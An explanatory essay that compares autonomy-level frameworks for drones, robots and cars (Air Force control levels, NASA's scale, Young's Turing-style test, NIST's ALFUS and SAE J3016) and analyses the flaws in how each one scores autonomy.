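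Planned aircraft had much higher grades. The Air Force and Navy combat drones were to demonstrate at least level 6. An Army programme for an armed unmanned helicopter aimed for level 8 or 9, with aircraft that would interpret general orders and search for targets together. According to the 2001 edition, the Navy aimed to demonstrate level 7 by 2008, and the Air Force level 6 by 2007 and level 8 by 2013. Aircraft in service changed more slowly. *The Autonomy Question*, written some years later for Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that squadrons of pilots and sensor operators still ran Global Hawk, and that officials expected full autonomy sometime in the decade after 2015.

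Both roadmaps plot the levels as a trend over time, next to a similar chart of processor speeds. But the levels are only ordinal, so the shape of the curve depends on the spacing someone chose between them. The chart can show that planners expected the combat drones to reach a higher level than Global Hawk, but it can't show that progress would speed up.

The grades also don't cover what an aircraft is permitted to do alone. The 2002 roadmap predicted that the services would need adjustable levels of autonomy, because the rules for using force differ between peacekeeping and open war.

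### Can one aircraft score well?

The roadmap's list requires a group of aircraft from level 5 upwards. *System Analysis Applied to Autonomy*, by Young, Yetter and Guynn, describes a NASA concept for a drone that would fly more than 1,000 kilometres to a severe storm and follow it for four to ten days. The drone would choose its path from its own wind measurements and adapt its controls if a control surface failed. Because it works alone, it would rank no higher than level 4, below a pair of drones that coordinate a simple plan written by their controllers.

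*Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* describes Clough's chart as cumulative, with each level adding abilities to the one below. An aircraft would therefore have to meet the group requirements of lower levels before reaching level 10, even though level 10 itself seems to allow an aircraft that operates alone.

The Air Force had practical reasons to value drones that could work in groups. During the 1999 Kosovo campaign, commanders kept crewed and unmanned aircraft in separate airspace. Daniel Leaf, who commanded an Air Force wing there, concluded that drones needed to gather in formation to overwhelm defences, adjust their timing on the move and see more than a narrow view of the ground, all of which depend on working with other aircraft.

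Coordination arguably also counts as autonomy. Bamberger (2006) observes that a swarm of remotely controlled drones needs one skilled pilot per drone, and that these pilots have to keep the aircraft out of each other's way in near real time. If the drones can do this themselves, they take over decisions that people used to make.

That argument justifies giving credit for coordination, but not ranking it above everything a single aircraft can do. Coordination is one more function, and a drone can be good at it and poor at others. It also poses different engineering problems. For the combat drones, the Office of the Secretary of Defense identified keeping the whole squadron working from the same plan as one of the hardest problems, which means checking that every aircraft has received each message and interpreted it correctly. A lone storm tracker doesn't have this problem, however independent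 it is. *Hierarchical Observe-Orient-Decide-Act Enabled UAV Swarms in Uncertain Environments* finds that a single decision cycle doesn't apply directly to a swarm, and *Autonomous Cooperative Levels of Multiple-Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (2024) proposes separate levels for cooperation. If coordination had its own score, a buyer who needs only one aircraft could ignore that score.

### NASA's shorter scale

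NASA's programme for high-altitude, long-endurance aircraft considered the Air Force levels and found them "too many and too nuanced" for its science missions. Young and colleagues describe the replacement, which has six levels based on the share of a pilot's time that an aircraft needs:

| Level | Description | Pilot's hands-on time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remote controlled | 100% |
| 1 | Simple automation | 80% |
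| 2 | Remotely operated | 50% |
| 3 | Highly automated or semi-autonomous | 20% |
| 4 | Fully autonomous | Less than 5% |
| 5 | Collaborative operations | No more than 100% for the whole group |

Someone with a stopwatch can check these figures at least roughly, which is a clear advantage over "battlespace" knowledge. But the measure excludes staff who operate cameras and instruments, so an aircraft at level 4 may still need several people.

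The shorter scale has the same problem with groups. Aircraft in a level 5 group only need to be at level 3 individually. Five of them, each needing 20% of a pilot's time, would occupy one pilot fully, while a single level 4 aircraft needs less than 5%. By the scale's own measure, the level 4 aircraft is more independent than the group or any one aircraft in it, but it ranks lower.

### Young's Turing test for drones

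Larry Young, a NASA engineer, then looked for a way to test performance. Young (2007), in *Feasibility of Turing-Style Tests for Autonomous Aerial Vehicle "Intelligence"*, adapted Alan Turing's proposal that a machine passes for intelligent if people can't tell its conversation from a human's. In the simplest version, pilots and drone operators watch a series of flying tasks, such as hovering, landing and turning to a target. People fly half of them and software flies the other half. The observers don't know which is which, and rate each task:

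- 1 if it looks like the work of a semi-autonomous system
- 2 for a fully autonomous system
- 3 for an inexperienced pilot
- 4 for an experienced pilot

Only the tasks that software flew count towards the score:

score = (1 + L) × (a/4) × R

L is the aircraft's level on NASA's scale, R is the observers' average rating, and a is a constant. With a set to 1.666, a level 5 aircraft that every observer mistakes for an experienced pilot scores 6 × 0.4165 × 4, or just under 10. A level 4 aircraft with an average rating of 3 scores about 6.2, and so does a level 5 aircraft with an average rating of 2.5.

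The formula therefore doesn't replace the levels, because it takes a level as an input. It also gives higher scores to aircraft that fly as a person would. Young lists slow or jerky movement among the signs that might reveal software is flying, but observers could also recognise a machine because it flies more precisely than any pilot, and give it a lower score for that.

Two further versions adjust for how hard the aircraft is to fly, using a rating scale that test pilots already apply to crewed aircraft. One of them also has observers rate a standard aircraft for comparison. The fourth version drops the guessing and compares results:

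score = c × (1 + L) × (1 − e^(−d × sA/sP))

Here sA is the software's average mission success, sP is the average for human pilots flying the same aircraft on the same simulated missions, and c and d are constants that the tester chooses. If d is 1, the last factor is 0.63 when the software does as well as the pilots and 0.86 when it does twice as well, so further success adds less. Dividing by the pilots' results helps separate the effect of the software from that of the airframe.

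Young thinks this version may suit complex missions best, though he calls the formula conjectural. The stated level still has a large effect on the result. If d is 1, a level 4 aircraft that only does as well as its pilots gets 5 × 0.63, or about 3.2 times c. A level 2 aircraft that does twice as well as its pilots gets 3 × 0.86, or about 2.6 times c. A buyer who wants successful missions might prefer to look at sA and sP directly.

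Young's check on the stated autonomy level may be the most useful part of the proposal. If the operator has to intervene during the simulated missions more than that level allows, the tester either discards at least some of the results or lowers the level. Preston's *Concept for an Aeronautical Design Standard (ADS)* (2020) goes further and makes the level an output of the assessment, determining the acceptable level from the probability that the system will fail to stay within operational limits.

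### What later frameworks kept

Clough later contributed to ALFUS, according to a NIST participant list. In 2012, the Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to stop organising its work around levels of autonomy. A later U.S. Air Force vision has no fixed grade for a whole aircraft. Under what it calls flexible autonomy, an airman and the machine can pass control of a task, a subsystem or the entire vehicle back and forth during a mission. This suits an aircraft whose operator is sometimes busy, but it makes a single grade for the aircraft almost useless.

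The autonomous control levels grade what an aircraft can do alone, so they can't be used to decide how much autonomy it should be allowed. Defense Daily's *Level of Allowed Autonomy Key Question for U.S. Air Force on Skyborg* reports that this was a central question for Skyborg, an Air Force project for cheap combat drones.

Numbered levels survived outside official policy. *Beyond Pixie Dust* (2022), from the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, assigns levels to separate functions and keeps core flying, the mission and teaming apart. Its example is a "missile truck", an unmanned aircraft that carries weapons in support of crewed fighters. For flying from take-off to landing without direct control from a remote pilot or the flight leader, the framework requires level 3, full automation, and lists level 5, autonomous, as desirable. Because teaming is rated separately, a missile truck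 that flies well alone is no longer marked down for not working with other aircraft.

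## Grading the mission and the surroundings as well: ALFUS

The autonomous control levels grade what an aircraft can do, but not how hard its surroundings are. A drone that replans its route over flat desert would get the same credit for replanning as one that does so inside a collapsed building. In 2003 NIST brought together people from more than 20 US government organisations to write a framework that would account for such differences, for unmanned machines on land, at sea and in the air. After 17 workshops, Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) set out the results so far and a long list of unsolved problems in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*.

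### Why a washing machine is not very autonomous

The group began by trying to define "autonomy levels" and soon found that a level would have to cover many factors. NIST's *Meeting Report for the First Federal Agencies Ad Hoc Working Group Meeting* (2003) lists task complexity, human interaction and environmental difficulty among them. At first the group used "level of autonomy" for all of these. Later it limited that term to a machine's independence from its operator and renamed the wider idea "contextual autonomous capability", which covers the missions a system can perform, the environments it can perform them in, and how independently of people it can do so.

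The group's example is a washing machine. Nobody has to touch it during a wash cycle, so on human independence alone it would score close to 10. A military scout vehicle whose operator steps in for a third of the mission would score lower, even though it has to cross unfamiliar ground and may meet an enemy. Huang, in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)*, distinguishes operating without a human from performing like a human. A washing machine does a simple job inside a closed case, so its scores for mission and environment would be close to 0.

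The framework kept its old name, which can confuse readers. If a robot is described as "ALFUS level 6", the 6 could be its score for human independence or a combination of all three scores.

The definition also does not clearly separate what a robot can do alone from what it is permitted to do alone, because it refers to the human independence that "can be allowed" during a mission. An operator who takes the controls at every junction out of caution lowers the robot's score, even if the robot could have managed alone.

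### The three axes

Each axis runs from 0 to 10 and has its own metrics:

- Mission complexity covers, among other things, how many subtasks the mission contains, how many machines have to work together, and what percentage of the mission the machine can do without a prepared plan.
- Environmental complexity covers how fast the surroundings change, how often the machine meets obstacles, and how many of its possible moves are good ones.
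- Human independence covers the share of mission time during which the operator intervenes, the operator's workload, and the kind of order the machine needs, from direct commands to its motors up to a whole mission. The group also considered using Sheridan's levels as a metric here.

The group summarised the metrics in a table of reference levels, which reads roughly as follows:

| Level | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence |
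|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Missions for teams of teams, planned entirely in real time | Highest risk and fastest change, least margin for error | Almost no operator time |
| 7–9 | Team missions with much real-time planning | Highly dynamic, complex and hostile | Person sets strategic goals and spends 6–35% of the time |
| 4–6 | Tasks for one vehicle with some real-time planning | Dynamic but simple | Person approves decisions, sets tactical goals and spends 36–65% of the time |
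| 1–3 | Tasks for one part of a vehicle | Static and simple, with low risk | Person decides, supplies waypoints and spends 66–95% of the time |
| 0 | Simplest tasks | Static and simple | Remote control |

The bands for operator time are the most concrete part of the table. If a mission lasts two hours and the operator is busy for 48 minutes, the share is 40% and the machine belongs somewhere between levels 4 and 6. As with NASA's scale of pilot time, the share can be measured with a stopwatch, so the same method could work for an AI agent. But the table doesn't separate the levels within a band. Users have to do that themselves, so one programme may rate a machine at 7 and another may rate the same machine at 9.

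The times can also conflict with the descriptions beside them. Suppose a robot asks for approval before every decision, but the operator replies so quickly that answering takes only 10% of the mission. The need for approval puts the robot at levels 4 to 6, while the operator's time puts it at 7 to 9.

Even the top of the axis was disputed. NIST's *ALFUS Workshop #7 Summary* (2004) records that military users expected people to stay involved about 5 to 10% of the time at the highest level, while researchers might still aim for zero.

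Other metrics for human independence are less clear. One is named as a ratio of human planning time to mission length but described as the share of the plan that people write. If it is the ratio, a one-hour patrol that took people two hours to plan would score 200%. The group rated operator workload as low, medium or high but didn't define those levels. It wondered whether to measure workload by the number of screens, the number of mouse clicks or the time an operator can safely look away.

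### Counting the good moves

Huang and colleagues wanted a measure of the environment that wouldn't depend on the machine. Their main proposal is the solution ratio:

solution ratio = number of possible choices / number of choices that serve the mission

Suppose a robot can move in any of eight directions. In an open field all eight are acceptable, so the ratio of possible to acceptable directions is 8/8, or 1. In an alley perhaps only two directions lead anywhere useful, and the ratio rises to 8/2, or 4. If rubble blocks every direction, the ratio is 8/0 and the environment counts as infinitely complex. A robot that can't move gets 0/0, which is undefined.

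The table of reference levels inverts this fraction. Its "solution/possibility ratio" is 1 for the field and 0.25 for the alley, and the lowest ratios get the highest level. Either version would work by itself, but an assessor who took the ratio from the definition and the level from the table would rate the field as more complex than the alley.

The ratio also leaves out difficulty unrelated to choice. A railway and a tunnel through rubble each offer only one way forward, which is the right one, so both have a ratio of 1, like the open field. The group therefore added a level of difficulty, which ranges from open ground to a passage too narrow for the machine. A bridge only about 5% wider than the machine is "highly restrictive". This level depends on the machine's size, although the measure was supposed to leave the machine out. The same bridge would be highly restrictive for a truck and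 easy for a robot the size of a suitcase.

An earlier approach was to list everything in the environment that might matter, such as soil, obstacles, weather and radio interference. This caused problems because the items affect each other. Clay may be easy to drive on until heavy rain, after which a light vehicle can hardly turn on it, so a score for soil type means little without a score for the weather.

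### From subtasks to a score

To score a mission, an assessor follows four steps:

1. Choose the metrics that apply and give each a weight. Until the group had agreed on better rules, the only permitted weights were 0, for an irrelevant metric, and 1.
2. Break the mission into tasks, and the tasks into subtasks, until the pieces are small enough to judge.
3. Score each of the smallest pieces on every metric.
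4. Combine the scores upwards, from subtask to task and from task to mission, usually by weighted averages. The assessor can also score the larger tasks directly, and the group hadn't decided which is better.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the sums with a robot that reconnoitres a route. One of its subtasks is to move to a standoff position, which is a place to observe from at a distance. The subtask scores 6 on a metric with a weight of 1 and 8 on a metric with a weight of 1.2. The printed calculation is:

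(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 15.6 / 2 = 7.8

This divides by the number of metrics. A weighted average has to divide by the total weight, which is 1 + 1.2 = 2.2:

15.6 / 2.2 ≈ 7.1

The printed method can produce scores outside the scale, so it isn't just a different convention. If the subtask scored 10 on both metrics, the result would be (10 + 12) / 2 = 11 out of 10. Small weights can make the result too low. If the metric that scored 8 were irrelevant and had a weight of 0, the result would be (6 + 0) / 2 = 3, even though the only relevant metric scored 6.

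The mistake also affects the task's overall score. If the only other subtask scores 5, the task gets 6.4 with the printed result and 6.0 with the corrected one. The example also breaks the rule that weights can only be 0 or 1, under which both metrics would count equally and the subtask would score 7.0. Huang and colleagues ask elsewhere whether the weights should always add up to 1. That would have prevented the error, because the weighted scores would then need no division.

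### Three machines with 15 points

An assessor who has a score for each axis could go on to average the three. Huang and colleagues think that the result would probably be too simple to describe a machine's capability. But they also ask whether designers could trade one axis against another, and give three profiles that each add up to 15. The machines in the last column are illustrations:

| Mission | Environment | Human independence | A machine that might fit |
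|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | A scout vehicle that plans part of its route and asks for approval |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | A robot mower in a garden where people walk about |
| 7 | 2 | 6 | A team of robots that share out work in an empty warehouse |

The shared total doesn't show differences that matter to a buyer. Huang and colleagues suggest that risk grows with the gap between what a mission requires and what the machine can do on any axis. If a mission requires 5 on all three, the scout vehicle has no gap, but the mower falls 3 points short on mission complexity and the warehouse team falls 3 points short on environment. Their higher scores on other axes don't make up for this, since better coordination wouldn't get the warehouse robots across a ditch.

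The total would be doubtful even if a buyer were willing to trade one axis against another. Adding the scores assumes equal steps across all three axes, but the scores are ordinal and nobody has measured the spacing between levels. A different spacing can change the ranking. If the upper levels of human independence are renumbered so that the old 8 becomes a 9, the levels stay in the same order and no machine has improved, but the mower now has 16 points and beats the scout vehicle. If the old 8 becomes a 7 instead, the mower has 14 points and loses.

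Some of the underlying metrics could be averaged. Operator time is one, since 40% is twice 20% and the mean for two missions of equal length has a clear meaning. The kinds of instruction a machine can accept can only be ranked, from motor commands through routes and tactical goals to whole missions. Nobody can tell whether the step from a route to a task is as large as the step from a tactical goal to a strategic one. Averaging these ranks with operator time therefore gives a number that doesn't measure anything.

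In an appendix, Huang and colleagues acknowledge the assumption of equal steps and try out a coarser scheme. Each axis gets 0 to 3 points, and the sum is the level, up to 9. Level 6 can come from 2 + 2 + 2 or from 3 + 3 + 0, and the 0 can be the score for human independence. A bomb disposal robot that a soldier steers by hand could therefore reach level 6 by doing complex work in a dangerous place. The group had ruled this out three years earlier. According to NIST, participants agreed that remote control is the lowest level of autonomy however hard the mission, and that the other two axes have a weight of zero under remote control.

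### Lowest score or average

Huang and colleagues accept weighted averages in many situations but prefer the lowest score when one ability depends on another. Their example is perception and tactical behaviour, which includes hiding a vehicle's intentions from an enemy. A robot that scores 2 for perception and 8 for tactical behaviour has an average of 5. But it can't hide its intentions from an enemy it hasn't detected, so the 2 better reflects what it can do.

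Taking the lowest score is also safer than averaging when the scales are ordinal. Renumbering the levels without changing their order can change which machine has the higher average, but not which has the higher minimum. This holds only if all the metrics share one scale. A 4 for perception has to mean about as much as a 4 for tactical behaviour, and the group had no test for that.

Huang compares three methods for the mission axis. "Serial" scoring adds up all the metrics and rescales the result, which is simple but could give a level 7 to a machine that responds far too slowly. "Parallel" scoring takes the lowest value, which gives more assurance but forces developers to spend heavily on every part of the machine. The "hybrid" method sorts the metrics into observing, orienting, deciding and acting, averages within each stage and then takes the lowest of the four averages.

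Suppose a robot has two metrics for each stage:

| Stage | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | 4 and 8 | 6 |
| Orient | 7 and 7 | 7 |
| Decide | 5 and 9 | 7 |
| Act | 6 and 8 | 7 |

The serial method gives 6.75, the parallel method 4 and the hybrid method 6. Whether the hybrid is a sensible compromise depends on what the 4 stands for. A good laser scanner may make up for a weak camera, but if the 4 is for noticing people and the 8 is for reading maps, a serious fault doesn't show in the average. Someone who knows the machine well still has to decide which scores can compensate for each other.

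### Problems the group left open

The mission and environment axes overlap. Huang and colleagues list adversaries among the things that make a mission complex, and enemy fire among the features of an environment. An assessor who scores an ambush on both axes counts it twice in any total. The group considered merging the axes but kept them separate, without settling which features belong on each.

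The weights had no agreed rules either, beyond the temporary limit to 0 and 1. Contractors asked for specific guidelines as early as 2004. Without them, a manufacturer whose robot has good planning software and poor sensors has a reason to give planning a large weight.

Another question was whether a fully autonomous ant is at the same level as a fully autonomous robot. Neither needs an operator, so both would score 10 for human independence, and only the other two axes would separate them. That difference is lost if someone reports only the 10. Comparing the two on the other axes also requires a common standard for missions and environments, which is hard to find for machines with different bodies. A large ground vehicle can cross a wide ditch but not a narrow bridge, while a small one may do the reverse. The group couldn't say whether either should score higher, or whether a ground vehicle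 should lose points because it can't fly. Better hardware, such as a longer arm or a sharper camera, also raises a machine's scores, and the group discussed adding a fourth axis for it.

The level can also change during a mission. Suppose a robot drives for an hour and its operator is busy for 12 minutes (20% of the time). Its nominal level is between 7 and 9. But if the operator spends those 12 minutes steering it by hand across a river, its momentary level at the crossing is 0. By the nominal figure, one person could look after five such robots, but if two of them reach the river together, one has to wait. Huang and colleagues usually applied the levels in the nominal sense, but hadn't settled how to define the difference between nominal and momentary levels. In 2024 Pittman was still looking for a way to measure the level a machine shows in operation.

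Finally, the procedure scores a machine on a particular mission. To grade the machine itself, an assessor might have to break down every mission it could perform in every environment, which the group expected to take an enormous amount of work.

### Who used ALFUS

The most important early user was the US Army's Future Combat Systems programme, which planned the Pentagon's largest family of increasingly autonomous robots. Its contractors already had a chart of autonomy levels, but according to NIST notes from 2004, the chart needed to be easier to measure and test. That October the contractors presented a spreadsheet for the ALFUS procedure and tried it on the programme's navigation system, splitting driving into layers of subtasks and scoring them on all three axes.

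Two other teams described their experience with ALFUS at the same workshop. David Knichel used it to work out what the Army needed from robots that would clean up after a chemical attack or similar contamination. A robot at the middle levels might know that it has to scan an object but not why, while a more advanced one would understand that the aim is decontamination and plan its own scan. Knichel compared the result to a thumbnail sketch and found that producing it made developers think through their requirements. ALFUS worked for the project, but Knichel wanted clearer guidelines for the metrics.

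Robert Smith of the Air Force Research Laboratory applied the metrics to unmanned aircraft operating around an airfield. Aircraft there may have to coordinate very closely, but their plans contain few branches because most steps follow a fixed sequence. The same mission therefore scores high on one metric of complexity and low on another. The autonomous control levels would not have shown this difference. Smith hoped to map the two systems onto each other.

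In both cases the teams gained a better description of the job, and neither depended on a final number. The Future Combat Systems contractors later proposed a much simpler scale for their programme, with five levels: remote control, teleoperation, human directed, human aided and autonomous. The group had developed much of its three-axis model for this programme, but the contractors' scale went back to a single axis, how much of the work the machine does.

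In 2004, according to NIST, the group planned to produce a software tool, a user guide, a white paper with plans for testing and validation, and short level descriptions for managers. By the end of 2007 it had stopped concentrating on the tool because members hadn't agreed on the metrics. In January 2008 it joined SAE International as a committee on performance measures for unmanned systems.

The vocabulary lasted better than the scores. By 2007, standards for unmanned systems and a Pentagon safety guide had adopted or cited the group's definitions. SAE International's *Unmanned Systems Terminology Based on the ALFUS Framework* (2025) still includes them. SAE reaffirmed the document in 2019 and "stabilized" it in June 2025, which means SAE no longer reviews the text regularly.

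### Testing the parts instead of the mission

RoboticLab lists five things that ALFUS lacks: a standard way to break down tasks, a way to test every mission, a way to handle metrics that affect each other, common scoring scales, and a method for combining everything into a final level. *A Non-Contextual Model for Evaluating the Autonomy Level* (Durst, Gray and Trentini, 2011) avoids several of these problems by leaving out the mission and the environment. Its measure, the Non-Contextual Autonomy Potential, uses tests of a ground vehicle's components to predict how autonomously the vehicle could operate. *Development of a non-contextual model for determining the autonomy level* (Durst, Gray and Trentini, 2013) extends the method to unmanned systems in general.

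The measure has two parts. One is an autonomy level from 0 to 3, which Hertel, Donald and colleagues (2021), in *Methods for Combining and Representing Non-Contextual Autonomy Scores for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, explain with drones:

- At level 0, the drone has sensors, but a person does all the flying and the drone builds no model of its surroundings.
- At level 1, it builds a model, for instance by detecting objects, but a person still steers.
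- At level 2, it plans paths from the model and a person picks one.
- At level 3, it carries out its plan without any human input during the mission.

The other part is a score for the quality of the components. Keeping the two parts separate avoids confusing autonomy with success. As RoboticLab explains, a machine that operates without help is at the same autonomy level whether it succeeds or fails completely.

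The original method then added the two numbers together, which brought the old problem back. Hertel and colleagues scored seven small drones on ten features, including flight time, charging time, camera resolution and the number of pre-programmed behaviours. They compared five ways of combining the features. With equal weights, all five ranked the same drone first, but the order of the rest varied. One drone came second under one method and last or next to last under the other four.

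Hertel and colleagues prefer to multiply the features instead of adding them, because a product doesn't depend on the units. They also plot the component score and the autonomy level on separate axes instead of adding them. But they then measure each drone's distance from the best one on the plot, which combines the two into a single number again. With multiplied features and weights they chose, the component scores run from about 3.2 to 8.5 and the levels only from 0 to 3, so the components dominate the distance. One drone at level 3 ends up further from the best drone than any other, including three at level 0. When Hertel and colleagues instead divide each feature by its highest value and add the results, the component scores run from 0.24 to 0.78 and the levels dominate.

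The level 3 grade for that drone is also generous. The definition requires a whole mission without human input, but the only evidence in their table is that the drone can plan around obstacles, avoid them and land by itself.

A non-contextual level stays the same wherever the machine goes, so a drone rated level 3 in an empty hangar is still level 3 in a forest. Someone with several drones therefore can't use the level alone to choose one for a particular job. *A Framework for Predicting the Mission-Specific Performance of Autonomous Unmanned Systems* (Durst, Gray and colleagues, 2014) addresses this with Mission Performance Potential, a measure that predicts how well a machine could perform a given mission at a given level of autonomy. It allows for performance to drop as autonomy rises, and for a machine to do well on one mission and badly on another. The paper calculates the measure for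 a drone tracking a target and compares the prediction with field tests.

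## Stating the conditions and who takes over: the SAE driving levels

An ALFUS assessor has to score a machine's surroundings, and the working group never settled how to do it. The levels for cars need no such score. Under J3016, the manufacturer of a driving feature states the conditions in which the feature should work and who has to act when it fails or leaves those conditions. The answers to a few yes-or-no questions then determine the level.

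In 2013 the German Federal Highway Research Institute, known as BASt, published a set of levels in a study of the legal consequences of automation. SAE International largely adopted them the following year, giving them new names and definitions and adding a sixth level for cars that can drive anywhere. This legal origin may explain why J3016's levels describe who does what rather than how good the software is, since a court has to know who was driving.

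In J3016, SAE International prefers the term "driving automation" and avoids the word "autonomous". It argues that even the most advanced driving systems don't govern themselves, because they run on algorithms and obey their users' commands.

### The driving task and its limits

The dynamic driving task is the real-time work of driving in traffic. SAE International divides it into six parts:

- steering
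- accelerating and braking
- watching the road, which includes recognising objects and events and preparing to respond
- carrying out the response
- planning manoeuvres, such as overtaking
- making the car noticeable with lights, horn and signals

The driving task doesn't include deciding where to go, when to leave or which route to take, so a passenger who gives a driverless taxi an address isn't driving it.

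A feature gets a level above 0 only if it performs part of the driving task continuously while responding to things such as other cars, lane markings and traffic signs. Automatic emergency braking doesn't qualify, because it acts only for a moment and doesn't change the driver's job. Neither does conventional cruise control, which holds a set speed even if the car ahead slows down. Adaptive cruise control keeps its distance from the car ahead, so it counts as Level 1.

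The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which the manufacturer designed a feature. It can include the type of road, the weather, the time of day, the speed and the place. One example in J3016 is a vehicle that operates only on a military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 miles an hour. All the conditions must hold at once, so the vehicle is outside its domain at dusk even if it is still on the base.

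The limits of a domain can be imprecise. A motorway feature may need visible lane lines but still handle a short worn stretch by using a map or following the car ahead. If the lines stay faint for longer, the feature has to prompt a human to take over, and its software determines when to do so.

Fallback is the response when the automation fails or leaves its operational design domain. J3016 treats it as separate from the driving task because a system may drive well and still be unable to handle its own failure. A person performing the fallback can either keep driving or bring the car to a minimal risk condition, while a system has to reach that condition by itself.

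The minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. Depending on the fault and the road, the car might park on the shoulder with its hazard lights on or stop in its lane. Despite the name, the remaining risk may still be considerable, for example when the car is standing in a motorway lane.

### Five questions in order

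These terms are enough to sort any driving feature:

1. Does the feature steer or control the speed on a sustained basis? If it does neither, it is at Level 0.
2. Does it do both at the same time? If it does only one, it is at Level 1.
3. Does it also do all the watching and responding? If a driver has to complete that part, it is at Level 2.
4. Does it also perform the fallback whenever one is necessary? If it relies on a person even some of the time, it is at Level 3.
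5. Does it have a limited operational design domain? If so, it is at Level 4. If it can drive wherever a typically skilled human could, it is at Level 5.

The answers divide the work as follows:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
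| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Each question applies only if the feature has passed the earlier ones. Some Level 2 cars, for example, brake to a halt if the driver no longer seems to be supervising. This resembles a fallback, but the driver still has to watch the road, so the feature stops at question 3.

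Assigning a level requires no weighing or averaging, and a reader who knows the level can work back to the answers that led to it. A reader can't do that with an ALFUS total of 15. SAE International also rules out in-between levels such as 2.5. A feature that can reach a minimal risk condition in most cases, but not all, is at Level 3, not a "partial" Level 4, because somebody has to be ready for the remaining cases.

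SAE International calls the levels nominal rather than ordinal, meaning that the numbers are labels and a higher one doesn't indicate a better or more sophisticated feature. That is right about quality, but the levels are ordered by how much the system does. From Level 1 to Level 4, the system does everything it does at the level below and one thing more. For the same road and conditions, a higher-level feature therefore leaves less for a human to do.

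### Lane centring under supervision

Steering features that feel much alike to a driver can fall at different levels. Lane keeping assistance steers only briefly, to bring a drifting car back into its lane, so the car stays at Level 0. Lane centring steers all the time, which makes it Level 1 as long as the driver controls the speed. If adaptive cruise control is also on, the car controls its steering and speed together, which makes it Level 2.

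Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, describes Mercedes-Benz's MB.Drive Assist Pro as a "point-to-point" driver-assistance system, with an early access programme in selected Californian cities from December 2026. To drive from one point to another, it has to steer and control the speed, but the driver still supervises. It is therefore at Level 2, even though it covers far more of a trip than a Level 2 system that only follows a motorway lane.

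A driver supervising a Level 2 feature has to notice events that the feature can't recognise or respond to, rather than just be available and wait for an alert. The driver also has to judge when the feature is suitable. Features at Levels 3 and 4 have to prevent their own use outside their operational design domain, but J3016 doesn't require this at Level 2, so a lane-centring system may keep steering on a road it wasn't designed for.

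Reliability alone doesn't raise the level either. A Level 2 system that covers 1,000 miles without the driver touching the wheel is still Level 2 as long as its manufacturer expects the driver to supervise.

### A traffic-jam system that may ask for help

Suppose a car has a feature for slow, dense motorway traffic. The driver joins a jam and switches the feature on. The system then performs the whole driving task, and the driver becomes what J3016 calls a fallback-ready user, who needn't watch the road but must be able to take over.

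SAE International distinguishes this readiness from monitoring. People notice a telephone ringing even if they weren't monitoring it. In the same way, the user should notice an alert from the car or an obvious fault, such as a burst tyre that pulls the car to the left. The user isn't expected to notice missing glass in a wing mirror.

If the car reaches a crash scene in the jam that the system can't handle, the system issues a request to intervene. It then has to keep driving for "at least several seconds" while the user takes over and steers around the wreckage. The car never needs to stop. J3016 doesn't give an exact time, just as Sheridan and Verplank gave none for their veto, so the designer has to find out how long a person needs.

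If the traffic clears while the user is asleep, the feature is outside its domain and the user may not take over. The car may have a "failure mitigation strategy" that stops it in its lane and turns on the hazard lights. SAE International treats this as a function of the vehicle, not as part of the fallback. The definition of Level 3 doesn't require it, so two Level 3 cars may behave quite differently when the user doesn't take over.

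General Motors plans to introduce an "eyes-off" system, first on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*. If "eyes-off" means that nobody has to watch the road, the system is above Level 2, but the phrase doesn't distinguish Level 3 from Level 4. The difference is whether the car depends on someone to take over when it asks. Cheng (2026), in *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*, mentions two Level 3 cars that have already received conditional access approval in China.

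### A driverless taxi in one city

A driverless taxi that works only in one city is at Level 4 if it performs the whole driving task and can always reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Waymo's cars in San Francisco are an example. Walford's September *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* (2026) reports that on 3 September 2026 one of them pulled itself over after detecting what the company described as a violation. This shows that the car can stop without a driver, but it is weak evidence of a working fallback, because under J3016 a stop is a fallback only if the car has failed or is leaving its operational design domain.

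A Level 4 taxi may get help from people. If it stops for an object in its lane, a remote assistant can look through its cameras, see that the object is an empty bag and tell it to proceed. If unexpected roadworks block the street, the assistant can supply a new path. The taxi stays at Level 4 because it does the driving in both cases. But if it sometimes relies on a remote person to perform the fallback, it is at Level 3, even if nobody is in the driver's seat.

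The area in which a Level 4 system operates can be very small. SAE International points out that driverless shuttles at airports have operated at Level 4 for decades, on enclosed courses that keep other traffic out. These shuttles are much easier to build than a Level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather, even though their level is higher.

This happens because the levels combine the division of work, covered by the first four questions, with the conditions, covered by the fifth. J3016 states that it "collapses these two axes" for simplicity. An accurate description of a feature must therefore give both its level and its operational design domain, for example "Level 4, at low speed, in the city centre". J3016 calls this pair a usage specification. It is a short profile, with a number for the roles and text for the conditions, so it avoids the ALFUS group's difficulty of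 scoring an environment. It also leaves many features unranked, since nobody can say whether driving in a rainy city ranks above or below driving on a dry motorway.

SAE International considers it incorrect to call such a taxi "fully automated". Someone who can't drive can use the taxi only inside its area, whereas a Level 5 car could take them anywhere a driver could go. But the boundary between Levels 4 and 5 isn't entirely clear. Under J3016, a car that can drive on every road in the United States may count as Level 5 even if legal or business reasons keep it out of Canada and Mexico. Elsewhere, J3016 notes that manufacturers may limit an operational design domain for business reasons, such as revenue or risk management.

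Suppose a company's taxis could drive anywhere, but the company offers rides in only one city because its customers are there. The taxis might be at Level 5 by the reasoning about Canada and Mexico, but their limited domain puts them at Level 4. An outsider can't tell which level applies without knowing why the company limits its service to that city. The SAE levels also mix up capability and permitted autonomy, though only at the top of the scale.

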